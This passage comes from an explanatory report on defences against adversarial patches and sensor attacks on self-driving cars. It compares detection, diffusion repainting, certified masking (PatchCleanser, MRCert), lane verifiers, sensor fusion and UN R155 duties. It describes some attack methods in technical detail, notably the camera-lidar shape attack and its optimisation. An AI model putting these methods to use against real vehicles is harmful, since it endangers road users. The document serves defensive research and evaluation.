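The absence of accuracy loss is surprising given Bunzel's results. One possible reason is that simulated roads vary less than photographs, so a model can ignore fragile features and still find the lines. The benefit from noise is also surprising, because Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on noisy images hardly helped against the fast gradient sign method. If the system adds the noise while driving, an attacker who knows this can compute a patch that works on average over many random draws of the noise, so measuring the protection requires testing against such a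 patch.

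## Finding, masking and certifying against patches

A developer can defend against patches by changing the images the model receives instead of retraining it. Some defences erase a suspected patch, and others cover parts of the image in turn. The evidence for some of these defences is limited to tests against particular attacks, while others come with a certificate, a proof that no patch within a stated limit can change the output on a given image.

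### Finding and erasing a patch

A computed patch often has sharper contrasts than its surroundings, looks unlike anything in the training images, or has an unusually large influence on the model's output. Software can look for any of these signs, then blank, blur or repaint the suspicious area.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared defences of this kind on 11 detectors, using patches that hide people. The table gives the average precision for people, where 100 is perfect. The worst case is the lowest score for any detector and attack.

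| Defence | How it finds the patch | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | Blocks that don't resemble normal image data | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Segmentation model | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Detector trained to find patches | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Areas of strong texture | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 56.2 | 12.0 |

LGS, a simple method from 2019, is within five points of the best average, but its worst case is far lower. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for driving. NAPGuard outlined the patches most accurately, but NutNet reduced the attacks' success more. A developer should therefore measure whether the detector finds the person again rather than how well the defence finds the patch.

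In a test with printed patches and a phone camera, the defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on, where average precision was 30–50% lower than at other angles. A car's camera often views pedestrians and signs from about these angles as the car approaches.

None of the attacks used to produce the table's results was adaptive. Zheng and colleagues report that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, although defences with complex or random models held up relatively well.

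In the linear model from earlier, an attacker might adapt to a defence that detects texture by building the patch from flat blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, which have much less texture than single-pixel noise. Each block can match only the majority of the 16 weight signs beneath it, so if those signs are unrelated, the patch keeps about 20% of its effect. The attacker then needs a patch covering about 8% of the image instead of 1.6%, which is more conspicuous but still works.

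### Repainting with a diffusion model

Erasing an area can also remove something the detector needs. Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, instead replace suspicious areas with plausible content from a diffusion model trained on clean images:

1. Divide the image into squares like a chessboard. Blank the "white" squares and let the diffusion model fill them in from the "black" ones.
2. Do the same with the colours reversed, then combine the two results into a completely repainted image.
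3. Measure how much each pixel changed, and smooth these differences to reduce noise.
4. Sort the pixels into two groups, one with small changes and one with large changes.
5. Keep the original pixels in the first group and use the repainted ones in the second.

The reasoning is that the diffusion model can reproduce a road or a coat from its surroundings, but not an adversarial pattern. With this defence, detectors reached an average precision of 89.3% under hiding attacks, and untargeted appearing attacks succeeded 24.8% of the time. Ma and colleagues also report strong robustness against adaptive attacks.

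The method's sorting step always produces two groups, so it repaints part of every image, even a clean one. This is worrying for a car, because the method might repaint a distant pedestrian who fits inside one square as empty road. The change would be large, so the software would treat the pedestrian as suspicious and keep the road. The method also assumes that patches look unlike normal images, which may not be true of DiffSign's fake signs, since they too come from a diffusion model.

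Stopping a well-known patch is weak evidence that a cleaning method works. *IAP* (2025) tested patches that are hard for people to see against six defences for classifiers, including two based on diffusion. An older patch, in the style of the toaster sticker, succeeded between 0% and 46.8% of the time, depending on the defence. The new patches had high success rates against all six, although the attacker apparently computed them on the target model without considering the defences. Some defences look for the area with the most influence on the model, but in about 70% of the new samples, the area of greatest attention didn't overlap the patch.

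### Randomised smoothing

A certificate avoids this contest because it covers every attack within its limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet. For small changes to the whole image, the best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019. The method runs the model on many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and outputs the most common label.

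Suppose the noise on each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has probability p_A and the next has probability p_B, no perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

can change the output. The length of a perturbation here is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The developer has to estimate the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

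With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing all of them by 2/255 gives a perturbation of length 0.43, which is inside the limit. A patch of only 5 by 5 pixels that changes each of its 75 values by 0.5 has length 4.33, almost seven times the limit. Covering it at the same probabilities would require a σ of about 3.4, more than three times the full range from black to white, and the model could hardly recognise anything through that much noise.

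For patches, derandomised smoothing blanks out most of the image instead of adding noise. The model classifies the image from one narrow vertical band at a time, and the band at each position contributes one vote. If the bands are 19 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of the 224 bands in a 224-pixel image. Each affected band can switch its vote from the correct label to a rival, which reduces the lead by two. If the correct label leads by more than 100 votes, no such patch can change the result.

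This certificate involves no sampling, but the model receives very little of the image. On ImageNet, an early version labelled 44.4% of unaltered images correctly and certified 14.0% against a patch covering 2% of the image. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that versions using vision transformers reach about 71% and 41%.

### PatchCleanser

*PatchCleanser* hides a small part of the image at a time instead of most of it, so it works with any accurate classifier. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so they choose a set of masks in which at least one will cover the patch wherever it is.

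For an image n pixels wide, a patch of at most p pixels and k mask positions along each axis, the spacing s and the mask width m are

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the spacing is 33 and each mask is 64 pixels wide. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. A patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 63, just inside the first mask. If it starts at pixel 33, the second mask covers it. Using the same positions vertically gives 36 square masks, each hiding about 8% of the image.

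#### Two rounds of masking

The defence then works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, output that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label and list every mask that gave a different one.
3. For each mask on the list, keep it in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn. If all the resulting labels match the one that mask gave alone, output that label.
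4. If no label passes this test, output the most common label from the first round.

Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The classifier still outputs "speed limit" for most of the one-mask copies, but it outputs "stop" for the copies in which the mask covers the patch. Adding a second mask to one of these copies doesn't change the label, because the patch is already hidden, so the defence outputs "stop".

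#### Why the output is guaranteed

The guarantee applies to an image x with correct label y if the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks:

f(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for all m₀ and m₁ in M

The two masks can be the same, so this also covers single masks. Let x′ be the same image with a patch added. If a mask m covers the patch, x′ ⊙ m and x ⊙ m are identical, and the attacker has no influence on the result. The defence can output a label at three points, and none of them can produce a wrong one:

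- **Agreement in the first round:** at least one mask covers the patch and gives y, so the labels can't all agree on a wrong one.
- **A label confirmed in the second round:** suppose a first mask leaves the patch visible and gives a wrong label. One of the second masks covers the patch, and that pair gives y, so the wrong label fails the test.
- **The most common label:** if this label is wrong, the mask that covers the patch is on the list. All its pairs give y, so the defence has already output y.

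The proof does not depend on what the patch contains, so it holds even against an attacker who knows the model's parameters and every detail of the defence. The classifier itself does not need to resist attacks, as long as it can still classify images correctly when areas are hidden.

Before deployment, the developer certifies test images whose correct labels are known. For each image, the developer checks 666 predictions, one for each of the 36 single masks and one for each of the 36 × 35/2 = 630 pairs of different masks. After deployment, an unaltered image usually needs only the 36 single-mask predictions, and each mask on the list adds up to 36 more.

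#### Accuracy and speed

On ImageNet, the best version labelled 83.9% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same vision transformer without the defence. For 62.1% of the images, it certified that no square patch covering 2% of the image could cause an error. It gives no guarantee for the rest, although many actual patches would still fail to cause an error.

On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the certified share was 96.4%. A sign reader also has far fewer classes than the full ImageNet's 1,000, but some of them differ by a single digit. If two masks can hide the first digit of a 30 km/h sign, the classifier can't tell it from an 80 km/h sign, so the certificate fails. Any method would have this limit, because if a patch is large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, no classifier can be certain which sign was there before.

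The table compares the defences that *PatchCleanser* timed, all for a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet image. The last column is the processing time divided by the 50 milliseconds between images in openpilot.

| Defence | Unaltered images | Certified | Time per image | Camera intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 14 ms | 0.3 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms | 0.9 |
| PatchCleanser, fastest setting | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms | 1.6 |
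| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 83.8% | 62.2% | 672 ms | 13.4 |
| Derandomised smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4,740 ms | 94.8 |

The two defences that keep up with the camera misclassify about half of all ordinary images. A car at 30 mph travels 9 metres while PatchCleanser, using 36 masks, processes one image. That might be acceptable for a sign visible from 50 metres away, since the software could check five or six images before the car reaches it. It would be too slow for a pedestrian who steps into the road. The masked predictions are independent, so several processors could share them, and newer hardware would also help. But a car has to classify many objects at once, which multiplies the work.

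### Newer certificates

The certificate described so far requires the correct label and an image known to be free of patches, and a car has neither. The car could instead check whether the model's label for the current image stays the same under every pair of masks. If it does, removing any patch within the limit wouldn't change the defence's output.

Zhou and colleagues prove that this check always fails if a patch has changed the model's label on an image that was certified before the patch was added. A mask that covers the patch restores the original label, so the labels disagree. PatchCleanser still outputs the correct label, but the failed check provides no proof that the label is correct.

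MRCert solves this by using up to four masks at once and applying different tests to images that seem clean and images that seem to contain a patch. The table gives results on unaltered ImageNet images for a 32-pixel patch. The last column shows the share of images that would keep a certificate after an attacker added a patch.

| Defence | Correct | Certified | Certified after any patch |
|---|---|---|---|
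| VOT (smoothing) | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE (masking) | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| MRCert (masking) | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images with real patches. Where a 32-pixel patch had changed the model's label, MRCert recovered and certified the correct one 24.8% of the time. A car could act on this kind of guarantee, but it is still missing for three out of four successful attacks. MRCert is also slow. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image. Openpilot's camera network would process almost 50 images in that time.

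#### A higher figure with a weaker proof

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher certified accuracy of 75.5% for a 2% patch on ImageNet, with 84.5% accuracy on unaltered images. The method needs only one round of masking, with the masks arranged so that at least k of them cover any possible patch. If the labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the method outputs that label. Otherwise, it outputs the most common one.

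The theorems show that the masks cover the patch, but not that this vote picks the correct label. Suppose k is 6, six masks cover the patch completely, and a seventh covers only part of it but still restores the correct label. The correct label then appears seven times. If every other mask gives the same wrong label, no label appears exactly six times, and the method outputs the wrong label. The 75.5% therefore shouldn't count as a guarantee in the same sense as PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

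CertMask's claimed gain in speed is also doubtful, because it uses many more masks than PatchCleanser. Its number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square of that number. With 48-pixel masks, a 32-pixel patch and sixfold coverage, however, the paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, more than the 666 predictions PatchCleanser needs for certification.

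### Raising an alarm instead

A defence can certify more images if it offers a weaker guarantee. In certified detection, the software is guaranteed either to give the correct label or to raise an alarm. Minority Reports, an early method, certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. However, when *PatchCleanser* compared the two methods at about 84% accuracy on unaltered images, both certified around 60%, so the higher figure comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images.

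These methods usually certify an image only if the model labels it correctly under every mask. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified detection to many images that the model mislabels or labels inconsistently under different masks.

An alarm is useful when a driver can take over. In a driverless car, an attacker could put up a patch to trigger the alarm and leave the car without a usable answer. If the car responds by stopping, the result is much the same as that of an appearing attack.

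### Detectors and images with several labels

PatchCleanser compares single labels, but a detector outputs a list of boxes. If a mask covers a car, the car's box disappears from the list even without an attack, so the lists from different masked copies rarely match.

DetectorGuard, an early certified defence for detectors, uses a separate, more robust model to find areas that seem to contain an object. If the detector has no box for one of these areas, a patch may be hiding something, so DetectorGuard raises an alarm instead of correcting the output.

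ObjectSeeker, by Chong Xiang and colleagues, is designed to recover objects hidden by a patch. The software draws lines across the image and makes two copies for each line, one with each side blanked. If a line misses the patch, one of its copies is patch-free, so the defender doesn't need to know the patch's size or shape. The detector runs on every copy, and the software removes duplicate boxes and adds the rest to those from the original image. An object is certified if, for every patch position considered, the detector finds it in at least one patch-free copy.

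Certification is hardest when the patch is on the object, because blanking the patch may also hide most of the object. The method doesn't protect against appearing attacks, since a false box in any one copy can reach the final list. Ma and colleagues point out that it handles only one patch per image.

Some classifiers list the objects in an image without locating them. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats this task as a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image contains a pedestrian, and applies PatchCleanser to each one. The questions can share the same masked predictions, so the running time needn't grow in proportion to the number of questions.

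Suppose an image contains a car, a pedestrian and a stop sign, and the classifier knows 80 kinds of object. Say the method certifies the answers for the car, the sign and 76 of the 77 absent objects. In the worst case, an attacker could make the classifier miss the pedestrian and report one object that isn't there. Certified recall, the guaranteed share of real objects that the classifier reports, is 2/3. Certified precision, the guaranteed share of reported objects that are real, is also 2/3.

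These bounds assume that the attacker can exploit every uncertified answer at once. This may be impossible with only one patch, because hiding the pedestrian might require a patch on the left of the image, while adding the false object might require one on the right. Jacob and colleagues use this limit on the attacker to prove tighter bounds.

On MS-COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes, the defence lowered average precision on unaltered images from 91.1% to 85.3%. Certified average precision was 44.9% on MS-COCO and 56.0% on a second set, PASCAL VOC. A car couldn't brake based on this output alone, because it doesn't include the locations of objects, but it could serve as a check on a detector that reports an empty road.

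### Attacks outside the certificate

A certificate covers only the attacks in its definition, which for PatchCleanser normally means one square patch up to a chosen size. The proof doesn't apply to a larger patch. The defender can plan for larger patches, but the masks then hide more of the image. The share of ImageNet images certified falls to 46.1% for a patch covering 8% of the image and to 20.5% for a patch covering a quarter of it.

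*PatchCleanser* can also certify images against patches of other shapes and against several patches at once, but it certifies fewer of them. In tests on 500 ImageNet images, it certified 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image, but only 49.8% against every rectangle of up to that area. It certified 45.8% against two squares of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single square of 2%. To handle two patches, the defence uses pairs of masks instead of single masks, and certification has to check sets of four. With 36 masks, there are 58,905 possible sets of four different masks.

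Many of the attacks described earlier fall outside even these limits. The stop-sign stickers formed several separate patches, and the posters covered the entire sign. A mask large enough to cover a vehicle's camouflage would also cover the vehicle. A projected pattern or a shadow can extend across a sign, and dots on the lens can affect several parts of every image. The dirty road patch is a single rectangle, but a certified label does not guarantee correct steering.

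The size limit is also hard to choose for a moving car. A patch that covers 0.1% of the full camera image at 50 metres covers about 10% at 5 metres, because its height and width in the image both grow tenfold. A certificate for patches of up to 2% would apply at first, but would no longer apply once the car was within about 11 metres of the patch and had little room left to stop.

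## Checks in the vehicle and duties on its maker

A certificate for a single image doesn't account for most of the information available to a moving car. The car has recordings of the same road from a moment earlier, and it may also have a map, lidar or radar. Software outside the attacked model can compare the model's output with any of these sources and reject the output if it conflicts with them. The attacker then has to fool both the model and the check at the same time.

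### Earlier images and maps

A check over time relies on the limits of how objects can move. Suppose a car approaches a stationary lorry at 15 metres a second and its camera records 20 images a second. The distance should fall by 0.75 metres from one image to the next. Software can predict each new distance from the last one,

Z_predicted = Z_previous − v·Δt

and distrust any measurement that is off by more than, say, 2 metres. If a road patch made the lorry's distance jump from 12 metres to 30, the check would catch it. But an error that grows by half a metre per image would pass every time and add up to 10 metres within a second. So would an error that was there from the first image, because the software would have no correct measurement to compare it with.

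Checks over time work best against attacks that come and go. In the shadow attack on lane detectors, tracking the lines from frame to frame blocked roughly three in five false lanes. The sign memory in some commercial cars is also a check over time, but it keeps false signs as well as real ones.

A sticker on a sign can't change a map. A map with the correct 35 mph limit would have contradicted the 85 mph reading that McAfee's tape produced. Checking a car's position in its lane takes much more precision. The dirty road patch had to move a car only 0.735 metres to count as a success on a highway, so a position estimate accurate only to within a few metres wouldn't reveal the shift. Khan and colleagues explain that driving systems often reach centimetre accuracy by combining satellite positioning with motion sensors, but fake satellite signals can corrupt that estimate too.

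Maps also go out of date, and they don't show pedestrians or new roadworks. When a sign and the map show different speed limits, the software could obey the lower one, which is usually safer. However, an attacker could then use a fake sign to slow the car to 5 km/h.

### A second model for lane lines

Finding lane lines in an image is difficult, but deciding whether a line is real once a model has found it is a simpler yes-or-no question. In 2021, Xu, Ju and Wagner, in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, gave this question to a second, much smaller network. It works as follows:

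1. Fit a smooth curve to the points that the lane detector reports for a line.
2. At each point on the curve, take a short row of pixels centred on it and turned to match the curve's direction.
3. Stack the rows into a straight strip, so that bends and perspective no longer affect its appearance.
4. Run the strip through a three-layer network that labels it real or fake.

The team trained the verifier on real lines from a public set of road images and on fake ones, which they made by drawing curves that start on a real line and then veer away. They also used adversarial training. The lane detector needs no retraining, so a carmaker could update the verifier separately.

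The verifier detected 96% of non-adaptive attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255, 90% of adaptive ones and 98% of patch attacks. It accepted about 95% of real lines. It added about 10% to the processing time, reducing the speed from 29.8 to 27 images a second.

These rates depend on how many real lines the verifier is allowed to reject. The table shows the share of fake lines it missed at different settings. The last two columns are for a patch of constant size in the image and one that shrinks with distance, as a patch on a road would.

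| Real lines rejected | Small changes, non-adaptive | Small changes, adaptive | Constant patch, adaptive | Shrinking patch, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.0% | 49.6% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

When the verifier is set to reject at most 1% of real lines, it misses almost half of the adaptive attacks that make small changes to the whole image.

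The adaptive attack was also weaker than it could have been. It first fooled the lane detector and then changed the pixels along the false line to fool the verifier, without calculating how the second step affected the first. When Xu and colleagues repeated the two steps up to four times, the verifier missed fewer fake lines (4.4%, down from 9.8%), which suggests that each step was reversing the other's effect. The researchers leave an attack that optimises both steps together to future research.

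The team got the 98% for patches by giving the verifier the false line the attacker wanted instead of the line the detector produced, because the patches changed the detected lines only near the patch. The detector's line, a real one with a slight bend, may be harder to recognise as fake.

All the attacks were digital, and the team tested only one lane detector, LaneNet. The verifier judges a line partly by how the pixels along it look, so a false line made with ordinary road paint might pass. Sato and Chen's drawn lines, which forced simulated cars out of their lanes more often than a black-box patch did, would be a useful test.

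### How fusion combines detections

A second model that uses the same camera can make the same mistakes as the first. A different kind of sensor seems to offer a more independent check, and researchers who fool a camera-based system often recommend adding one.

In late fusion, each sensor's network first produces its own boxes. The software projects a lidar box b_L into the camera image, using the known positions of the two sensors, and matches it to a camera box b_C if

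IoU( Proj(b_L), b_C ) > τ

where IoU is the overlap measure used earlier for sign boxes (shared area divided by combined area), and τ is a threshold. If both boxes are 60 pixels wide and equally tall, and one lies 20 pixels to the side of the other, they share 40 pixels of a combined width of 80, which gives an IoU of 0.5.

The software also needs a rule for objects that only one sensor detects. Suppose that each sensor misses 1% of real objects and reports an object in 0.1% of empty scenes, and that the two sensors' errors are independent.

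| Rule | Real objects missed | Phantoms reported |
|---|---|---|
| Use one sensor | 1% | 0.1% |
| Report an object if either sensor detects it | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Report an object only if both detect it | 2% | 0.0001% |

Under the "either" rule, an attacker has to fool both sensors to hide an object but only one to create a phantom. The "both" rule reverses this. A system that combines the sensors with a trained network has the same trade-off, but its engineers can't easily tell which sensor's data will prevail when the two disagree.

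Some tasks rely almost entirely on one sensor, so there is little data to combine. Lidar can confirm that a sign is there and measure its shape, but the car generally depends on its camera to read the number.

### One object against two sensors

The 0.01% in the table depends on the sensors failing independently. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, designed objects that make the camera and lidar fail at once. The team altered only the objects' shape, because changing an object's shape affects both the camera image and the lidar scan, whereas a sticker changes its colour but barely affects lidar. They started with digital models of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, and moved the corner points of the surface so that the cone looked worn or damaged.

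In notation close to that used earlier, they searched for the altered object S′ that minimises

E_{t∼T} [ L_a(t(S′)) + λ·L_r(S′, S) ]

where S is the original object and no corner point may move more than a set distance in any direction. The transformations t turn the object and shift it along the ground, so that it works for a car approaching from different positions. The term L_r keeps the surface smooth enough to print and above the road.

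The main term, L_a, is the sum of the camera and lidar networks' confidences in the object. The systems under attack combined the two networks' outputs with hand-written rules, which have no useful gradient. Using the sum avoids this problem, because if neither network detects the object, the rules have no detections of it to combine.

The attack also needs a gradient through the lidar's processing. Many lidar networks don't use the individual points directly. Software first divides the space around the car into cells and records, for example, how many points each cell contains. A point is either in a cell or not, so moving it slightly usually changes nothing and the gradient is zero. Cao and colleagues replaced this sharp boundary with a steep curve. In one dimension, for a cell of width 1 and a point at distance d from its centre, the degree to which the point belongs to the cell is

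½ − ½·tanh( μ(d − ½) )

With μ = 20, a point just inside the boundary (d = 0.45) counts as 0.88 of a point, and one just outside (d = 0.55) counts as 0.12. This is close enough to the real rule for the attack to work against that rule too, and it gives the attacker a gradient to follow.

#### Results

The white-box attack targeted Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems. It succeeded more than 91% of the time in tests of three kinds of object, each in 100 recorded road scenes. Objects designed for one fusion algorithm also worked against others about 75% of the time.

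The team then printed the objects. A lidar unit on a real vehicle failed to detect one of them in 107 of 108 frames. The team tested camera and lidar together only in a miniature set-up, where both missed the object from 85–90% of 20 random positions. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

These results disprove the assumption that at least one sensor will always stay correct. A second sensor may still help, since the attacker needed full knowledge of both networks and had to leave a solid object in the road, which an attack using a sticker on a sign doesn't require. The miniature test is also weak evidence about a full-size car approaching at speed.

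The attack's objective included camera and lidar but not radar, so radar-based emergency braking might still prevent a crash. Cao and colleagues argue against relying on it because a study they cite found that emergency braking in popular cars failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time, and because a car behind may hit one that stops suddenly. But a brake that works 40% of the time would still prevent many of the crashes in the simulator.

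An attacker can also tamper with the sensors themselves. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes an attack by researchers in Munich that can affect either lidar or a camera, but only if someone sticks tape over the sensor. A car could check for such tampering before it sets off, but it can't check at that point for an object further down the road.

### Recommending fusion without testing it

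Researchers propose sensor fusion as a remedy more often than they test it. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies published between 2019 and 2025, 16 of which propose defences that use several sensors. They found that these proposals often lack evidence that fusion would stop the attack in question, let alone one coordinated across sensors. They cite only four studies of coordinated attacks, and only 15 of the 48 studies they reviewed include real-world tests.

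Khan and colleagues also say that about 75% of the studies offer no defence or only a narrow one. By their own count, 16 studies offer a broader defence, which leaves 67%, but this small discrepancy doesn't affect their conclusion.

In their own demonstration, they made a fusion system detect a pedestrian who wasn't there by inserting a picture of a pedestrian into a camera image and a matching cluster of points into the lidar scan. The model gave the fake pedestrian a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene.

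This is weak evidence of a practical threat. The team edited the data directly rather than producing either signal with a laser. They estimate that an attack on a road would require synchronising the two signals to within 10 to 50 milliseconds, and a car at 30 metres a second travels up to 1.5 metres in that time. The model was also a version of PointPillars, originally a lidar-only design, so the false points may have been enough to create the pedestrian without the picture.

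Using several sensors stops most attacks designed for a camera alone, at least when the attack hides an object and another sensor can detect it. It protects much less against an attacker who plans for all of the sensors.

### False alarms and the driver

Any check that can reject a false detection can also reject a true one. At its main setting, the lane verifier rejects about 5% of real lines. With two lines in each image and 20 images a second, it would raise about two false alarms every second.

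The software could raise an alarm only after the same line fails five times in a row. If the errors were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one in 22 hours of driving. If the verifier catches an attack in 90% of images, there would still be an 89% chance of five failures in a row within half a second. By then, a car under a lane attack might have drifted about 12 centimetres.

However, real errors are correlated. If the verifier rejects a worn line once, it will probably reject it again in the next image, so the true rate of false alarms would be much higher. Engineers would have to measure that rate on ordinary roads.

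Even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one encounter in a million involves an attack, the check catches 90% of attacks, and it raises a false alarm in one ordinary encounter in 10,000. A million encounters then produce about 100 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so fewer than 1% of alarms are real.

The response to an alarm therefore has to be safe even when the alarm is false. Hard braking is a poor choice because it risks a collision with the car behind. Xu and colleagues leave the safest response to their verifier's alarms as an open question. One reasonable option is to ignore the suspicious line, hold the previous course for a moment and slow down gently. This would do little harm if the line was real, though it wouldn't work for long on a bend.

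In a level 2 car, the software can also alert the driver, but this helps only if the driver has time to respond. The dirty road patch steers a car to the edge of its lane faster than a driver can react, so the software has to correct that kind of error itself.

A driver has more time to react to a missed stop sign than to a sudden swerve, since a car at 30 mph takes 3.7 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before the sign. Tesla's reply to Keen Lab, that the driver can always take over, is therefore more convincing for missed signs.

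### What the rules require

Carmakers have legal duties on cyber security in many countries. The main text is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It makes cyber security a condition of type approval, the official permission to sell a model of vehicle. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the vehicle-security company VicOne, it has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

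A manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cyber security, which an authority reviews at least every three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must also assess the risks, protect the vehicle in proportion to them, and test the protection before approval. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle, and must refuse approval if the manufacturer hasn't done enough.

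An annex lists threats that every risk assessment must cover. None mentions an altered sign, a false road marking or an adversarial perturbation. The table shows the closest entries and the protection the annex prescribes for each.

| Listed threat | Prescribed protection | Why it doesn't fit an altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| False messages, such as fake satellite signals | Verify that messages are authentic | A sign has no digital signature to verify |
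| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Secure systems that have remote access | The attacker doesn't use remote access |
| Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | The attacker never touches the car |

The annex's example for the last entry is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records that the countries applying the regulation voted 35 to 0 in 2023 to improve its explanations and examples of spoofing. The current examples, however, still concern messages sent to the vehicle. The annex also suggests countering manipulated sensor data by comparing data from different sources, the principle behind sensor fusion, but it does so in an entry about tampering with monitoring systems.

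The list omits attacks on perception, but a carmaker still can't ignore them, because its risk assessment must also cover "any other relevant risk". UNECE defines a risk as the potential for a threat to exploit a vehicle's vulnerabilities and cause harm, and a stop sign altered with stickers seems to meet that definition. The regulation defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, so a manufacturer might argue that a sticker is not a cyber threat. That reading seems too narrow, because it would exclude an attack computed specifically to make an electronic component fail.

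The larger weakness is that the regulation sets no test for such attacks and no minimum level of resistance. A manufacturer that rates the risk as low and does little might gain approval, as might one that runs adaptive attacks on its whole system.

After the sale, the manufacturer must monitor vehicles in use, check whether its protections still work against newly identified threats, and deal within a reasonable time with threats that need a response. It must report the results to the authority at least once a year. A published attack on a car already on sale should therefore prompt a review.

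#### Engineering standards and advice

The regulation sets out what a manufacturer must achieve but leaves much of the method open. VicOne says manufacturers widely use ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for cyber security engineering in road vehicles, to meet it. The regulation mentions the standard only in a footnote, as an example of what the authorities' experts should know. The footnote also lists two standards on vehicle safety, but not ISO/PAS 8800, a later specification on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

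In the United States, the most relevant official text on these attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST report whose guidance is voluntary and creates no legal standard. It classifies attacks and describes defences and their limits, but does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use. A carmaker can therefore use it to plan tests but not to decide when a car is safe enough. When NIST announced an earlier edition, it used road markings that mislead a driverless car as its example and warned that developers have no foolproof defence.

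### Malicious use on public roads

Eykholt and colleagues, McAfee and Keen Lab staged the best-known attacks on signs and lanes as tests to expose weaknesses. These tests show what an attacker could do, but not how often real attacks happen.

Official wording can blur this difference. Vassilev and colleagues refer to "well-known cases" in which perturbations caused stop signs to be misclassified and autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes. These descriptions match the experiments by Eykholt's team and Keen Lab, neither of which involved a driverless car.

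Crash totals don't show whether adversarial attacks have caused any crashes. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the American road-safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but don't give the causes. If an altered marking did cause a crash, investigators could easily blame an ordinary perception error, particularly if the attacker had removed the marking or rain had washed it away.

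The United Nations regulation requires vehicles to provide data for analysing attempted and successful attacks. To be useful for analysing an attack on perception, that data would have to include the camera images, because a log showing only that the car detected no stop sign can't show whether the sign had stickers on it. Manufacturers must also include relevant information on new attacks in their yearly reports to the approval authority, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish those reports.
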